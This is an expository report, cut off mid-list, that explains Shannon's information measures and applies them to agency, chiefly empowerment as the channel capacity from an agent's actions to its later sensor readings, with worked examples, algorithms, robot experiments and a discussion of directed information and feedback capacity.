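# Shannon's information measures applied to agency and control: empowerment, optimization power and goal-directedness in bits

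## Shannon's measures and what gives them operational meaning

Information-theoretic measures of agency express in bits how much control an agent has, how far it has steered events, or how strongly its behaviour points to a goal. Researchers on artificial agents and AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend) build them from the mathematics of communication. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations. Optimization power is minus the logarithm of the probability that an outcome at least as good would have occurred without the optimizer. Maximum entropy goal-directedness compares how well a goal predicts behaviour with how well uniform chance predicts it.

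The agency measures build on the theory Claude Shannon introduced in 1948 in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*. He treated communication as the problem of reproducing at one point a message selected at another. He set aside the meaning of messages as irrelevant to the engineering problem, which was to design equipment that works for every message in a set of possible messages. Engineers kept his measures because he proved theorems showing how they limit the compression of messages and the rate at which messages can be sent through noise. Whether the agency measures have anything comparable behind them is a separate question for each.

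### Four quantities and a faulty lever

Suppose a lever with two positions moves a platform up or down. The platform goes the way the operator intended nine times in ten and, at random, the opposite way one time in ten. Information theorists call this a binary symmetric channel. A channel is any arrangement of inputs and outputs with a fixed probability of each output given each input. Here the input X is the intended direction and the output Y is the direction the platform moves.

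Entropy is the average uncertainty about a random variable before anyone learns its value:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Entropy is the average surprise of the outcomes, where an outcome with probability p has a surprise of −log₂ p and is weighted by p. The lever malfunctions 10% of the time, so a malfunction has a surprise of 3.32 bits and a normal movement has a surprise of 0.152 bits. The entropy of whether the lever works is therefore 0.1 × 3.32 + 0.9 × 0.152 = 0.469 bits. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, which is the maximum for two outcomes, and a certain outcome has an entropy of 0.

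Now add a watcher who sees the platform but not the operator. If the operator chooses up and down equally often, the watcher begins with 1 bit of uncertainty about the intention. Once the platform has gone up, "up" has a probability of 0.9 and the remaining uncertainty is 0.469 bits. This remainder is the conditional entropy, H(X|Y), which Shannon named the equivocation. Mutual information is the average reduction:

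I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits

A lever that works 90 per cent of the time conveys only about half a bit. Shannon gave a similar example of a line that carries 1,000 binary symbols a second and gets one in a hundred wrong. It transmits 919 bits per second, rather than 990, because the recipient does not know which symbols are wrong. If the output had nothing to do with the input, half the symbols would still match by chance, and counting matches would give a rate of 500 bits per second for a line that transmits no information. For the same reason, a lever that fails half the time has a mutual information of zero, while one that fails every time has a full bit, because an observer who knows about the fault can infer the operator's choice from the opposite movement. Mutual information therefore depends on how reliably the platform's movement reflects the operator's choice,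 and not on whether the operator gets what they want.

Relative entropy, or KL divergence, compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

D(P‖Q) = Σ p(x) log₂ [p(x)/q(x)]

Let P be the lever's true record, 0.9 and 0.1, and let Q be the forecast of someone who treats every pull as a coin flip. The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is 0.531 bits. Reversing the roles gives 0.737 bits, so relative entropy is not a distance in the usual sense. An ideal code uses about log₂(1/q) binary digits for an outcome to which its designer gave probability q, and D(P‖Q) can be read as the average number of extra digits used because the designer believed Q when P was true. Shannon's own illustration of coding uses four letters with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 average 1.75 digits per letter, which equals the entropy. A designer who thought the letters equally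 likely would use two digits for each, and the excess of 0.25 digits per letter equals the relative entropy.

Mutual information is itself a relative entropy. Feinstein (1954), in *A New Basic Theorem of Information Theory*, wrote it as the average log ratio between the joint probability of input and output and the product of their separate probabilities, which is what the joint probability would be if the two were independent. (Readers of the 1948 paper should know that Shannon used the words "relative entropy" for something else, the ratio of a source's entropy to the largest value it could have with the same symbols.)

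Channel capacity is the last of the four. As Roweis (2005), in *Channel Capacity*, explains, mutual information depends on the channel's transition probabilities, which the sender cannot change, and on how often the sender uses each input, which the sender can. Capacity is the largest value that any choice of input frequencies achieves:

C = max over p(x) of I(X;Y)

An operator who chooses "up" nine times in ten conveys only about 0.211 bits per pull, because the watcher could have guessed most of the choices. Choosing the two directions equally often conveys the most, 0.531 bits per pull, which is the lever's capacity.

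### The noisy-channel coding theorem

So far, capacity is only the maximum of a formula, and its definition doesn't tell us what anyone could do with the lever. Connecting the two first requires a definition of good communication that doesn't mention mutual information. *Information Theory* (Roughan, 2013) provides one. A code's rate is the number of message bits it sends per use of the channel. A rate is achievable if there are longer and longer codes at that rate whose worst-case probability of error goes to zero. The operational capacity is the supremum of the achievable rates. Shannon's theorem is that the operational capacity equals the maximum of the mutual information. TU Berlin's *Channel Capacity* splits the theorem into the two halves that textbooks call achievability and converse.

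Achievability means that for any rate below the capacity of 0.531 bits per pull, and any error tolerance above zero, some code meets the tolerance if its blocks of pulls are long enough. The converse is that no code can make the error vanish at rates above capacity. Shannon showed that a sender who exceeds capacity by some amount leaves the receiver with at least that much uncertainty. At 0.6 bits per pull, the watcher of the lever is left with at least 0.069 bits of uncertainty about the message per pull, whatever the code.

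The surprising half of the coding theorem was achievability, the result that the error probability can approach zero without the rate doing the same. With repetition, the obvious remedy for noise, the rate does sink towards zero. MacKay (2003), in his textbook on information theory, works this out for a channel with the lever's 10 per cent error. Sending each bit three times and taking a majority vote cuts the error to about 3 per cent, at a third of a bit per use. A sellable disk drive needs an error probability of about one in 10¹⁵, which takes some 60 copies of every bit. By the coding theorem, some code achieves the same error probability at half a bit per use, thirty times as fast. By averaging over random codes, Shannon showed that good ones must exist, but he did not construct one.

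A code that Shannon credited to R. Hamming illustrates the converse. It encodes four message bits in seven symbols and corrects any single error. Its rate of 4/7, or 0.571, is above the lever's capacity, so no code at that rate, whatever its length, could bring the error close to zero. Hamming's code fails on the roughly 15 per cent of seven-pull blocks that contain two or more malfunctions. The same code decodes every block correctly on another channel Shannon described, where each block of seven symbols has either no error or exactly one, with all eight cases equally likely. That channel's capacity is exactly 4/7, so the code attains it.

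Entropy and conditional entropy have theorems of the same kind. Shannon proved that, over a noiseless channel, the average number of binary digits used per source symbol can get arbitrarily close to the source's entropy but not below it. For conditional entropy, he imagined an observer who sees both the channel's input and its output and sends corrections over a second line. For the lever, that line needs a capacity of at least 0.469 bits per pull to make errors arbitrarily rare.

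Feinstein wrote in his introduction that definitions of intuitive concepts are reasonable and useful mostly because of theorems that start from the new definitions and end in concepts people already had. He pointed out that the coding theorem lets us define capacity without mentioning information, as how fast the number of input sequences a receiver can reliably tell apart grows with their length.

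The theorem holds under conditions, and they matter a good deal once somebody carries the formula elsewhere.

- The sender uses the same channel many times. In the simplest version the noise strikes each use independently, with probabilities that do not drift.
- The blocks are long, which means delay. The receiver has to wait for a large sample of the noise before judging what the sender meant. For a single pull the capacity of 0.531 guarantees nothing, and the platform still goes the wrong way one time in ten.
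- Sender and receiver agree on a code beforehand, and in Shannon's setting they design it around known noise.
- Success means only that the receiver identifies the message. An operator who signals with the lever may send the platform up and down hundreds of times in the course of one message, and nothing in the theorem depends on where it ends up.

### Justification by axioms

Another way to defend a measure is to list the properties it ought to have and prove that only one formula has them. Shannon did this too. He required that a measure of uncertainty be continuous in the probabilities, that it grow with the number of outcomes when all are equally likely, and that the uncertainty of a choice made in two steps equal the uncertainty of the first step plus the expected uncertainty of the second. The third requirement restricts the formula most. For example, a choice among three options with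 probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6 is the same as a fair coin flip followed, half the time, by a choice with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3. Its uncertainty should therefore be that of the coin plus half that of the second choice, and entropy gives 1.459 bits either way. Shannon proved that only −K Σ p log p, with K a positive constant that sets the unit, satisfies all three requirements.

Shannon then wrote that the theorem and its assumptions were in no way necessary for the theory, and that he included them mainly to make his later definitions plausible. He added, "The real justification of these definitions, however, will reside in their implications."

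Later writers have mostly kept to this view. *Extropy* (2011), which proposes a companion measure to entropy, cites a lecturer, Caticha, who said that Shannon and the physicist E. T. Jaynes both warned against making too much of the derivation. Jaynes recognized how much depended on the third axiom and was not convinced that anyone had adequately justified the claim of uniqueness. *Combinatorial Information Theory* calls the axiomatic basis austere and sterile, partly because other lists of desirable properties lead to other entropies, and the method itself provides no way to choose between the lists.

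*All you need is log* (2026) reports a theorem that supports this complaint. Shannon entropy meets four natural requirements, including that the uncertainties of independent variables add, but so do Hartley entropy, which is the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, and positive mixtures of the two. Hartley entropy ignores probabilities, so it assigns 1 bit each to the lever's record and a fair coin. Requiring continuity for two outcomes rules it out. Relative entropy also needs an extra condition, because additivity on independent pairs only narrows one broad family of divergences to positive combinations of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P), without picking the direction. Axioms are still useful for showing researchers what a formula commits them to, and writers on optimization have since tried the same approach by explicit analogy with Shannon's theory. But researchers need the coding theorems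 to learn how many digits a message needs, even if they accept all of Shannon's axioms.

### "The Bandwagon" and a test for borrowed measures

By the mid-1950s the vocabulary of information theory had spread widely. In 1955 Louis de Rosa, chairman of the radio engineers' professional group on information theory, asked in an editorial whether the group should extend its interests to fields such as management, biology, psychology and linguistics. Shannon replied in a one-page editorial, *The Bandwagon* (1956). He thought information theory had been given more importance than its accomplishments justified, and that its prosperity could collapse overnight once people realized that a few exciting words do not solve all their problems. He cautioned that its basic results are aimed in a very specific direction, which may not be relevant to psychology or economics. The core of the theory is a branch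 of mathematics, and he held that people should understand that mathematics and its use in communication before applying it elsewhere.

In the note, Shannon said he believed that many of the concepts would prove useful in other fields, and he found some results already promising. But he wrote that establishing an application "is not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain", and he asked for hypotheses and slow experimental testing. Whether people sometimes act like ideal decoders, for example, is an experimental question that no theorem can settle. Pierce (1973), in *The Early Days of Information Theory*, judged that many who first talked or wrote about the theory had not really understood it.

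Shannon's warning gives no test for telling a sound use of information theory from one that borrows only its vocabulary. The following sections grade each measure by the strongest mathematical result behind it. This report devised the grading scale; information theorists have no standard one.

- An operational theorem is a proof that a quantity equals the best performance attainable at a task whose definition does not mention the quantity. Capacity has one, and so does entropy.
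- A one-sided bound is a proof that a quantity limits performance from above or below, without a proof that anyone can reach the limit.
- An internal property is a theorem about the formula itself, such as the fact that I(X;Y) equals I(Y;X). It has no consequences for what anyone can do.
- Formula only means that the measure has the same algebraic form as one of Shannon's quantities and none of these results behind it.

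A one-sided bound is easy to mistake for a forecast. An inequality that Feinstein used, which textbooks credit to Robert Fano, sets a minimum chance of a wrong guess based on the uncertainty that remains after an observation. With two equally likely possibilities and 0.469 bits of remaining uncertainty, no guesser can be wrong less than 10 per cent of the time. Someone watching the faulty lever, which reverses in 10 per cent of pulls, can achieve exactly that minimum. A lever that never reverses but visibly jams with probability 0.469 leaves the same uncertainty and has the same capacity. But the watcher has to guess at random after every jam, and so is wrong in about 23 per cent of all pulls. The bound holds for both levers, but as a forecast it would give less than half of the second lever's actual error rate.

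Each grade applies to a measure in a particular setting. Shannon's channel coding theorem gives capacity an operational meaning when a sender and receiver share a code and can wait for long blocks to finish. To claim that meaning for the same maximum computed between a robot's motors and its camera, one has to show that those conditions hold or prove a new theorem for that case.

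## Empowerment: the capacity of the channel from actions to future states

*All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, 2005) proposed using the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later sensor readings as a utility function, a score for the agent to raise. Designers would not have to change this function for each new task.

### The 2005 definition

Engineers who build adaptive robots usually write a reward function for the task and rewrite it when the robot or the task changes. Klyubin and colleagues wanted a score that depended only on how an agent's actuators (the parts it acts with) affect its sensors. They summed up the advice as "everything else being equal, keep your options open". One of their examples was the board game Othello, in which players do well to keep many moves available. Money and social rank also give their holders more options.

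Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv also gave an evolutionary motive in *Empowerment*, a companion paper from the same year. Natural selection gives feedback mostly through death, and populations are too small to try many behaviours, so an animal would benefit from a local signal of how good its situation is. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) wrote in *Empowerment*, an overview of the field's first eight years, that the work so far had not settled this hypothesis.

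A count of available actions would not serve as the score, since several actions can have the same effect and one action can have several. Channel capacity allows for both. Let the agent start in state r and carry out n actions, and let S be its sensor reading after the last one. Its n-step empowerment is

E(r) = max over p(a₁,…,aₙ) of I(A₁,…,Aₙ; S | r)

The maximum is taken over every way of choosing action sequences at random, including ways that never use some sequences. An agent with a hundred actions that all lead to the same reading has an empowerment of 0 bits. One that can reliably bring about either of two readings has 1 bit. Empowerment measures what the agent could do from r, whether or not it ever does it.

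An agent's empowerment can depend on what it knows about the starting state. Suppose the lever from the previous section never malfunctions, but an electrician reverses its wiring on a random half of all days. An operator who knows today's wiring has 1 bit of empowerment every day. For an operator who doesn't, "up" and "down" each raise the platform half the time, so empowerment is 0 bits. Salge and colleagues report that knowing more about the starting state never lowers average empowerment.

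Klyubin and colleagues built on the psychologist J. J. Gibson's view that animals see places in terms of what they can perceive and do there. But Gibson had rejected Shannon's measure for perception because the world does not communicate with an observer. The companion paper replied that earlier work on control had used information theory without assuming that anything intends to communicate.

### Interventions and uncontrolled noise

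The actions in the definition must be independent of whatever normally prompts the agent to act. Suppose a robot opens an umbrella whenever it sees dark clouds. In a log of its behaviour, an open umbrella predicts a wet sensor an hour later, so the two share mutual information even though umbrellas do not cause rain. If we open the umbrella at random times instead, the correlation disappears. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, therefore disconnected the actions from the sensors and chose them at random, which they compared to removing the agent's controller and studying the empty shell. A log of ordinary behaviour is enough only when we can rule out common causes, such as the clouds, and any influence of the sensor readings on the actions.

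In most research on empowerment, the agent chooses its whole sequence of actions before it begins. A version for agents that observe as they act uses directed information instead of mutual information.

Randomness that the agent cannot influence adds nothing to its empowerment. Mutual information is symmetric, so it equals H(S) − H(S|A), the entropy of the reading minus the entropy that remains once we know the actions. If the agent's camera also shows a lamp that flickers on and off at random, the lamp raises both terms by 1 bit and leaves the difference unchanged. But noise that disturbs the agent's own effects lowers the value, which is why the faulty lever conveyed 0.531 bits instead of 1.

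*Intrinsic Motivation in Dynamical Control Systems* (Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues, 2023) contrasts empowerment with causal entropic forcing, a proposal that agents should raise the entropy of their future paths. A leaf in a gale has high path entropy because it has many possible futures, but its empowerment is 0 because it cannot influence which of them occurs.

### A grid with five actions

An agent on an unbounded square grid can move one cell in any of four directions or stay put, and its sensor reports its exact position. The world is deterministic, so the actions determine the final position and H(S|A) is 0. Maximizing mutual information then means maximizing the entropy of the final position, which is largest when all reachable positions are equally likely. In any deterministic world where the agent can bring about finitely many distinct readings, empowerment is therefore the logarithm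 of the number of those readings.

After one step the agent can be in any of 5 cells, so its empowerment is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. After two steps it can be in any of 13, which gives 3.70 bits. Klyubin and colleagues give the general count as 2n² + 2n + 1 cells after n steps. If the agent starts in a corner, with walls on two sides, it can reach only 6 cells in two steps, and its empowerment is 2.58 bits.

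The two-step case also shows the effect of the maximization. Of the 25 sequences of two actions, five end where the agent began (staying twice, or going out and back in any of the four directions), while only one reaches the cell two steps due north. If the agent chose evenly among the 25 sequences, it would end at its starting cell more often than at any other, and the mutual information would be 3.54 bits. To reach the maximum of 3.70 bits, it has to choose sequences so that it ends in each of the 13 cells equally often.

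### The Blahut-Arimoto algorithm

When actions have random effects, counting no longer works, so researchers usually find the maximum with an algorithm that Blahut and Arimoto published separately in 1972 for communication channels. The algorithm takes as input the probability p(s|a) of each reading s after each action sequence a.

1. Give every sequence a starting probability p(a), usually the same for all. None may be zero, because the algorithm cannot raise a zero.
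2. Work out how often each reading would occur overall: q(s) = Σ p(a) p(s|a).
3. Score each sequence by the relative entropy between its own readings and that overall distribution: d(a) = Σ p(s|a) log₂ [p(s|a)/q(s)]. A sequence with distinctive effects scores high.
4. Multiply each p(a) by 2 to the power d(a), then rescale the results so that they add up to 1.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when the average score, Σ p(a) d(a), has almost ceased to change. That average is the estimate of empowerment.

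For example, a robot can wait or push a crate, and a push moves the crate half the time. If the robot starts with equal probabilities for the two actions, the crate moves in a quarter of trials. Waiting scores 0.415 bits and pushing scores 0.208, for an average of 0.311. Waiting scores higher because its result is certain, whereas a failed push looks like waiting. Step 4 therefore lowers the probability of pushing from 0.5 to 0.464, which raises the average score to 0.317 bits. Over further rounds, the probability of pushing settles at 0.4. Both actions then score 0.322 bits, which is the robot's one-step empowerment.

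Treating all actions as equally likely takes less computation than the search, but it can greatly underestimate empowerment, as Jung, Polani and Stone (2012) explain in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*. Suppose 99 of an agent's 100 actions lead to one state and the last leads to another. With equal probabilities, the mutual information is only about 0.08 bits. In a single round, the algorithm moves half of the probability onto the last action and reaches the channel's capacity of 1 bit.

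The drawback is that the number of action sequences grows exponentially with the horizon n. On the open grid, ten steps give nearly 9.8 million sequences but only 221 reachable cells. In Jung and colleagues' version, the computation in each round grows with the square of the number of sequences. In 2011, Anthony and others proposed a shortcut that keeps only the few short sequences that contribute most and extends those.

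### Continuous actions and sensors

Capacity can be infinite when actions and states can take any value in a range, as a motor's torque and a joint's angle can. A real number has infinitely many digits, so an agent that could set and read one exactly could store any amount of information in it. Sensor noise alone does not make capacity finite, because an agent that can push as hard as it likes can space its actions far enough apart to distinguish them despite the noise.

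Researchers therefore assume some noise and limit the actions, most often by capping their power, which is the average of the squared action. If the reading equals the action plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, the capacity at power P is ½ log₂(1 + P) bits. The capacity is 1 bit at a power of 3 and 2 bits at a power of 15, and it grows without limit as P increases.

With several motors and several sensors, suppose the readings are a linear function of the actions plus independent noise of variance 1. A standard matrix factorization, the singular value decomposition, rotates the coordinates so that each direction of action affects only one direction of reading. The result is a set of separate channels, each with a gain σᵢ that says how strongly an action shows up in the reading. The agent's remaining problem is how to divide its power among them:

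C = max Σ ½ log₂(1 + σᵢ²Pᵢ), with the Pᵢ adding up to at most P

(Salge and colleagues print σᵢ without the square, but the square follows from their own change of coordinates.)

The solution is called water-filling because it resembles pouring an amount P of water into a tank whose floor has height 1/σᵢ² under channel i. The depth of the water above each part of the floor is the power that channel should get. For gains of 2 and 1, the floor heights are 0.25 and 1. A total power of 0.5 is too little to cover the higher floor, so it all goes to the stronger channel and yields 0.79 bits. A total power of 10 covers both floors, so the channels get 5.375 and 4.625, and the capacity is 3.49 bits.

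In a second state, the agent has a single channel with a gain of 3, whose capacity is 1.23 bits at a power of 0.5 and 3.25 bits at a power of 10. A weak agent therefore has more empowerment in the second state than in the first, while a strong agent has less. Salge and colleagues describe this reversal in a simulated pendulum. With a weak motor, an agent that seeks empowerment swings the pendulum up and holds it upright. With a strong enough motor, it can leave the pendulum hanging, since it can reach everything that matters from there. They chose a power limit because it makes the problem tractable, and they note that fixed upper and lower bounds would suit a real robot arm better.

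Most physical systems are not linear, and no general formula for their capacity exists. The crudest approximation sorts the continuous values into bins and treats the system as discrete, but the bin edges can create differences in empowerment that the system itself does not have. Suppose an agent on a line can move 0.2 in either direction or stay put, and we round its position to the nearest whole number. At 1.0 all of its actions lead to the same bin, so its empowerment is 0 bits. At 1.5 they lead to two bins, so its empowerment is 1 bit, although the line is the same everywhere.

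Jung and colleagues avoided bins by keeping a finite list of actions, assuming each leads to a Gaussian distribution of outcomes, and using random samples from those distributions to estimate the scores in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. This handles nonlinear dynamics but takes a lot of computing. Salge and colleagues favour a faster method that treats the system as linear around its current state, which reduces the problem to water-filling, but they give no bound on the error. Tiomkin and colleagues extended linearization to longer horizons. They followed the path the system would take without control, calculated how a small push at each moment would change each later state, and applied water-filling to the resulting matrix of sensitivities. Their method assumes weak actions. A controller that used it balanced inverted pendulums.

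### Experiments with boxes, mazes and pendulums

In the first experiments, Klyubin and colleagues tested whether empowerment picks out places that people would also find interesting or useful. They put a box on the open grid and calculated five-step empowerment for the cells around it, varying whether the agent could push the box and whether its sensor reported the box's position. Without a box, the agent can reach 61 cells in five steps from anywhere, so its empowerment is 5.93 bits everywhere.

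| | Agent senses the box | Agent does not sense the box |
|---|---|---|
| Box cannot move | 5.86 to 5.93 bits | 5.86 to 5.93 bits |
| Agent can push the box | 5.93 to 7.79 bits | 5.93 bits everywhere |

A fixed box is an obstacle, so empowerment is lower near it. A box that the agent can push and sense raises empowerment nearby, because the agent can end in the same cell with the box in different positions. If the agent can push the box but not sense it, being able to push it does not increase empowerment.

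They also tried a 10-by-10 maze, where five-step empowerment ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) in the most cramped places to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells) in the most open. Ten-step empowerment tended to be higher in cells with a shorter average distance to all the others, so calculating it over only ten steps gave a fair idea of how central a cell was in the whole maze. Anthony and others later found similar correlations in box-pushing worlds and random networks. Salge and colleagues caution that nobody knows how general the correlation is. In the box world, it fails when the agent's horizon is too short to reach the box.

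Jung and colleagues calculated empowerment in a noisier world, a standard test problem in which a taxi on a 5-by-5 grid collects and delivers a passenger and each move has a 20 per cent chance of going in a random direction. Three-step empowerment was generally highest in the middle and lowest in the corners, but it also rose around a waiting passenger and, once the passenger was aboard, around the destination. These are the places a taxi driver ought to go, although the calculation didn't specify them as goals. Part of the rise at the destination occurred simply because the simulation moves the taxi back to the centre after each delivery, which gives the agent one more place it can reach.

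Klyubin and colleagues also used empowerment to design the agent itself. They placed an agent on a grid with a signal source in the middle and used simulated evolution to choose up to 20 points around the agent at which to measure the signal. The sensor reported only which point had the strongest signal. Evolution favoured sensors that gave high four-step empowerment, with a small penalty for each point. Near the source, the best sensors were clusters of points that revealed the agent's position. In the 2008 version of the experiment, agents that started 12 or more cells away did best with arcs of points that revealed only the direction of the source. When the researchers instead fixed the sensor and evolved the actions, many different sets of actions did equally well.

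In the pendulum experiments, a "greedy" controller at each moment took the action that led to the next state with the highest empowerment. In the 2008 paper, the agent could push a cart left or right with a force of 10 newtons, with a pole hinged on top. The researchers considered all 1,024 sequences of ten pushes and sorted the pole's final angle into 101 bins. Once the pole leaned too far for any push to save it, empowerment was zero. The greedy controller kept the pole balanced without being told to. A pole that leaned slightly while swinging back towards the vertical had up to 0.07 bits more empowerment than an upright one, but the agent could not get into such states by its own actions.

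Jung and colleagues went on to three harder problems:

- A pendulum whose motor was too weak to lift it in one go. Using three-step empowerment, the agent swung it back and forth, raised it and balanced it for the whole 20-second run. Its path was nearly the same as that of a controller optimized for this goal.
- A bicycle that falls over unless the rider steers and leans. The agent kept it up for 20 seconds from a wide range of starting angles, and in many of the failures no rider could have saved it.
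- An acrobot, a two-jointed figure like a gymnast on a bar with a motor only at the hips. It swung itself up into a handstand and stayed there.

None of these agents had a reward for balancing, but their designers helped them in other ways. For the handstand, Jung and colleagues gave the acrobot a third action besides full force in either direction, a balancing controller they had derived for that position. They also chose the horizon, the length of each action and the amount of noise for each problem by trial and error. The problems themselves suit empowerment, because the engineer wants to prevent falls and a fall leaves the agent without control. Jung and colleagues think empowerment is best suited to tasks of staying "alive" in this sense.

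### Horizon, resolution and the choice of outcome

An agent's empowerment has a definite value only after we choose how far ahead to look, how finely to measure and what to count as the outcome.

A short horizon can miss constraints that lie beyond it. In the middle of a locked 3-by-3 room, an agent has 2.32 bits of one-step empowerment, the same as in an open field. With two steps it has 3.17 bits in the room and 3.70 in the field, and with five steps it has 3.17 and 5.93. A very long horizon is no better for choosing where to go. In a 10-by-10 maze with no sealed-off parts, an agent with 100 steps can get from any cell to any other, so every cell has log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. An agent that can do everything from everywhere has no reason to prefer one place to another, which Salge and colleagues call the "Tragedy of the Greek Gods".

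Finer measurement raises empowerment without changing what the agent can do. An arm that can stop anywhere along a metre has about 100 distinguishable positions, or 6.64 bits, with a sensor that resolves centimetres, and about 1,000, or 9.97 bits, with one that resolves millimetres. If every state gains the same amount, a greedy controller behaves as before, but a finite set of actions limits how much a state can gain. Jung and colleagues' pendulum had 125 action sequences, which limited its empowerment to 6.97 bits. The differences in empowerment between states, which guide the agent, disappear with too little noise because nearly every state comes close to that limit, and with too much because the effects of different actions overlap.

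Empowerment also depends on what counts as a different result. The 2005 companion paper gives the example of turning a page with the left hand or the right. The result is the same if we consider only which page is open afterwards, but different if we include what the reader felt and saw along the way. On the open grid, the agent has 3.70 bits after two steps if the outcome is its final cell. If its sensor reports only the column, there are five possible readings and it has 2.32 bits. If the outcome includes its position after the first step as well as the second, it can tell all 25 action sequences apart and has 4.64 bits.

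More recent papers make these choices explicit. Tiomkin and colleagues define empowerment with separate quantities for the length of the action period, the gap after it and the length of the observation period. In *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, Takahashi and Hayashi (2026) want to compare machines by their empowerment per joule of energy, so they have to specify the conventions. They take the agent's own observation as the outcome by default and ask researchers to say so if they use the full state of the environment instead. They also ask for the horizon, the estimation method, and the measurement resolution or noise model, and they require the resolution or noise model to be the same for all systems compared. They recommend reporting a curve of the highest empowerment available at each energy budget rather than a single figure.

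## Does the channel coding theorem apply to an agent's actions?

Empowerment is defined as a channel capacity. The noisy-channel coding theorem gives capacity its practical meaning, but only for a sender who uses a channel many times to send messages to a receiver. An agent acts from a given state once, its actions change the state, and usually nobody is trying to decode the actions.

### Two levers with the same capacity

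The first section introduced two levers, each with a capacity of 0.531 bits: one that reverses in 10 per cent of pulls, and one that never reverses but sticks in 46.9 per cent. They behave very differently over one or a few pulls.

| | Lever that reverses | Lever that sticks |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per pull | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| One pull: platform goes the intended way | 90% | 53.1% |
| One pull: platform goes the wrong way | 10% | 0% |
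| Up to four pulls, stopping at the first movement: platform goes the intended way | 90% | 95.2% |

An operator who has only one pull to raise the platform should choose the lever that reverses. With four attempts, the lever that sticks is better. It is also better with one attempt if lowering the platform would crush someone. The right choice depends on the number of attempts and the harm a mistake would do, neither of which affects capacity. An agent that chose between the levers by their one-step empowerment would have no preference.

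The levers become equivalent over long messages, as the coding theorem implies. With a good code, an operator could send 5,000 bits in 10,000 pulls of either lever, with a chance of error well below 1 per cent.

### Repetition, a receiver and a policy

The definition of ten-step empowerment treats the ten actions as one input and the final sensor reading as one output, so it describes a single use of a larger channel rather than ten uses of a smaller one. A second use would require the agent to be back where it started, but on the open grid, an agent that has spent two steps moving to one of 13 cells is now in that cell.

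In a simulation, experimenters can restart an agent in state r thousands of times. Across those restarts, the agent could send messages to someone who saw only the final readings, at any rate up to E(r) bits per restart. The existing channel coding theorem therefore gives the empowerment of a state an exact operational meaning. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) likewise describes the operational reading of empowerment as a statement about coding in the limit of repeated uses. Agents outside simulations can rarely be restarted, so this experiment usually can't be run on them.

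The theorem also needs a receiver. Klyubin and colleagues' reply to Gibson justifies the calculation, because any two random variables have a mutual information whether or not anything intends to communicate. But it doesn't justify applying the theorem, which limits how often a receiver misidentifies a message and so requires a message and an agreed code.

The action probabilities that achieve capacity are usually a poor policy. The robot in the previous section, whose pushes move a crate half the time, reaches its capacity of 0.322 bits by pushing in 40 per cent of trials, so the crate moves in only 20 per cent. If its goal were to move the crate, it would push every time and succeed in 50 per cent of trials. The mutual information between its actions and the results would then be zero, because its action would never vary. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore use the maximizing distribution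 to score a state, not to model how an agent will act there.

### Deterministic worlds

None of these difficulties arises in a deterministic world. Each action sequence from a known state has exactly one outcome, so an agent that understands its world can bring about any reachable outcome on the first attempt. On the open grid, it can reach any of the 13 cells within two steps, whether or not anyone observes the result.

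In a deterministic world, empowerment equals the logarithm of the number of outcomes an agent can guarantee. Although the proof takes only a line, this counts as an operational theorem because we can define that number without mentioning information.

The equality fails when there is noise. Raising 2 to the power 0.322 gives 1.25 outcomes for the robot with the crate, but the only outcome it can guarantee is that the crate stays where it is. For each of the two levers, the same calculation gives 1.44 outcomes, but its operator can guarantee none. Very small noise matters little in practice. If each move on the grid failed once in a million attempts, the agent could still reach any of the 13 cells almost every time.

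### Directed information

Most agents live through one long history and choose each action based on what they have observed so far. The coding theorem can apply to such an agent if we treat the whole environment as a channel with memory, which the agent uses once per time step. But mutual information is then the wrong quantity, because it also includes the influence of observations on actions.

Suppose a lamp switches on or off at random every second. An agent has two buttons that aren't connected to anything, and each second it presses the one that matches what the lamp last showed. After ten seconds, the last nine presses match the first nine states of the lamp, so the presses and the lamp share 9 bits of mutual information, though the agent has influenced nothing. *Formal approaches to information hiding* (2011) explains that, in general, this happens because mutual information expresses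 correlation, and feedback increases correlation.

Tsur, Sabag and colleagues (2026), in *Directed Information*, trace the remedy to the engineer Hans Marko, who separated the information flowing each way between two communicating parties and applied the method to the social behaviour of two monkeys. James Massey built on Marko's work in 1990 and defined the directed information from a sequence of actions A to a sequence of observations O:

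I(A₁…Aₙ → O₁…Oₙ) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

Each term measures how much the actions up to step i help someone who already knows the earlier observations to predict observation i. Mutual information has the same expansion, except that every term contains all n actions, including those that come after observation i. For the lamp, every term of the directed information is zero, because the buttons the agent has pressed do not help to predict a random lamp.

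### Coding theorems for channels with feedback

A coding theorem for such a channel needs a sender, a message and a receiver. In the standard arrangement, the sender draws a message at random before the start, then chooses each input using the message and all the outputs so far. The receiver sees only the outputs and guesses the message at the end. The feedback capacity is the highest rate at which the chance of a wrong guess can go to zero as the horizon grows.

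If the sender is an agent, the channel's inputs are the agent's actions and the outputs are its observations. To send a message, the agent would have to know something in advance, such as a long random number, and act so that another party could recover the number from the record of the agent's observations. Feedback capacity is thus the highest rate at which the agent could send information through its own observations.

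Massey proved that no code can beat the largest directed information per step, which is a one-sided bound. Showing that codes can reach it took longer. *A Coding Theorem for a Class of Stationary Channels with Feedback* describes an early attempt by Sekhar Tatikonda as a "heroic effort" but finds the proof not completely satisfactory. Tatikonda and Mitter, in *The Capacity of Channels with Feedback* (2009), presented a theorem with both halves, in four steps:

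1. They replaced actions with strategies. A strategy is a complete plan that fixes what to do after every possible run of outputs. With two inputs and two outputs there are 8 sequences of three inputs but 2 × 4 × 16 = 128 three-step strategies.
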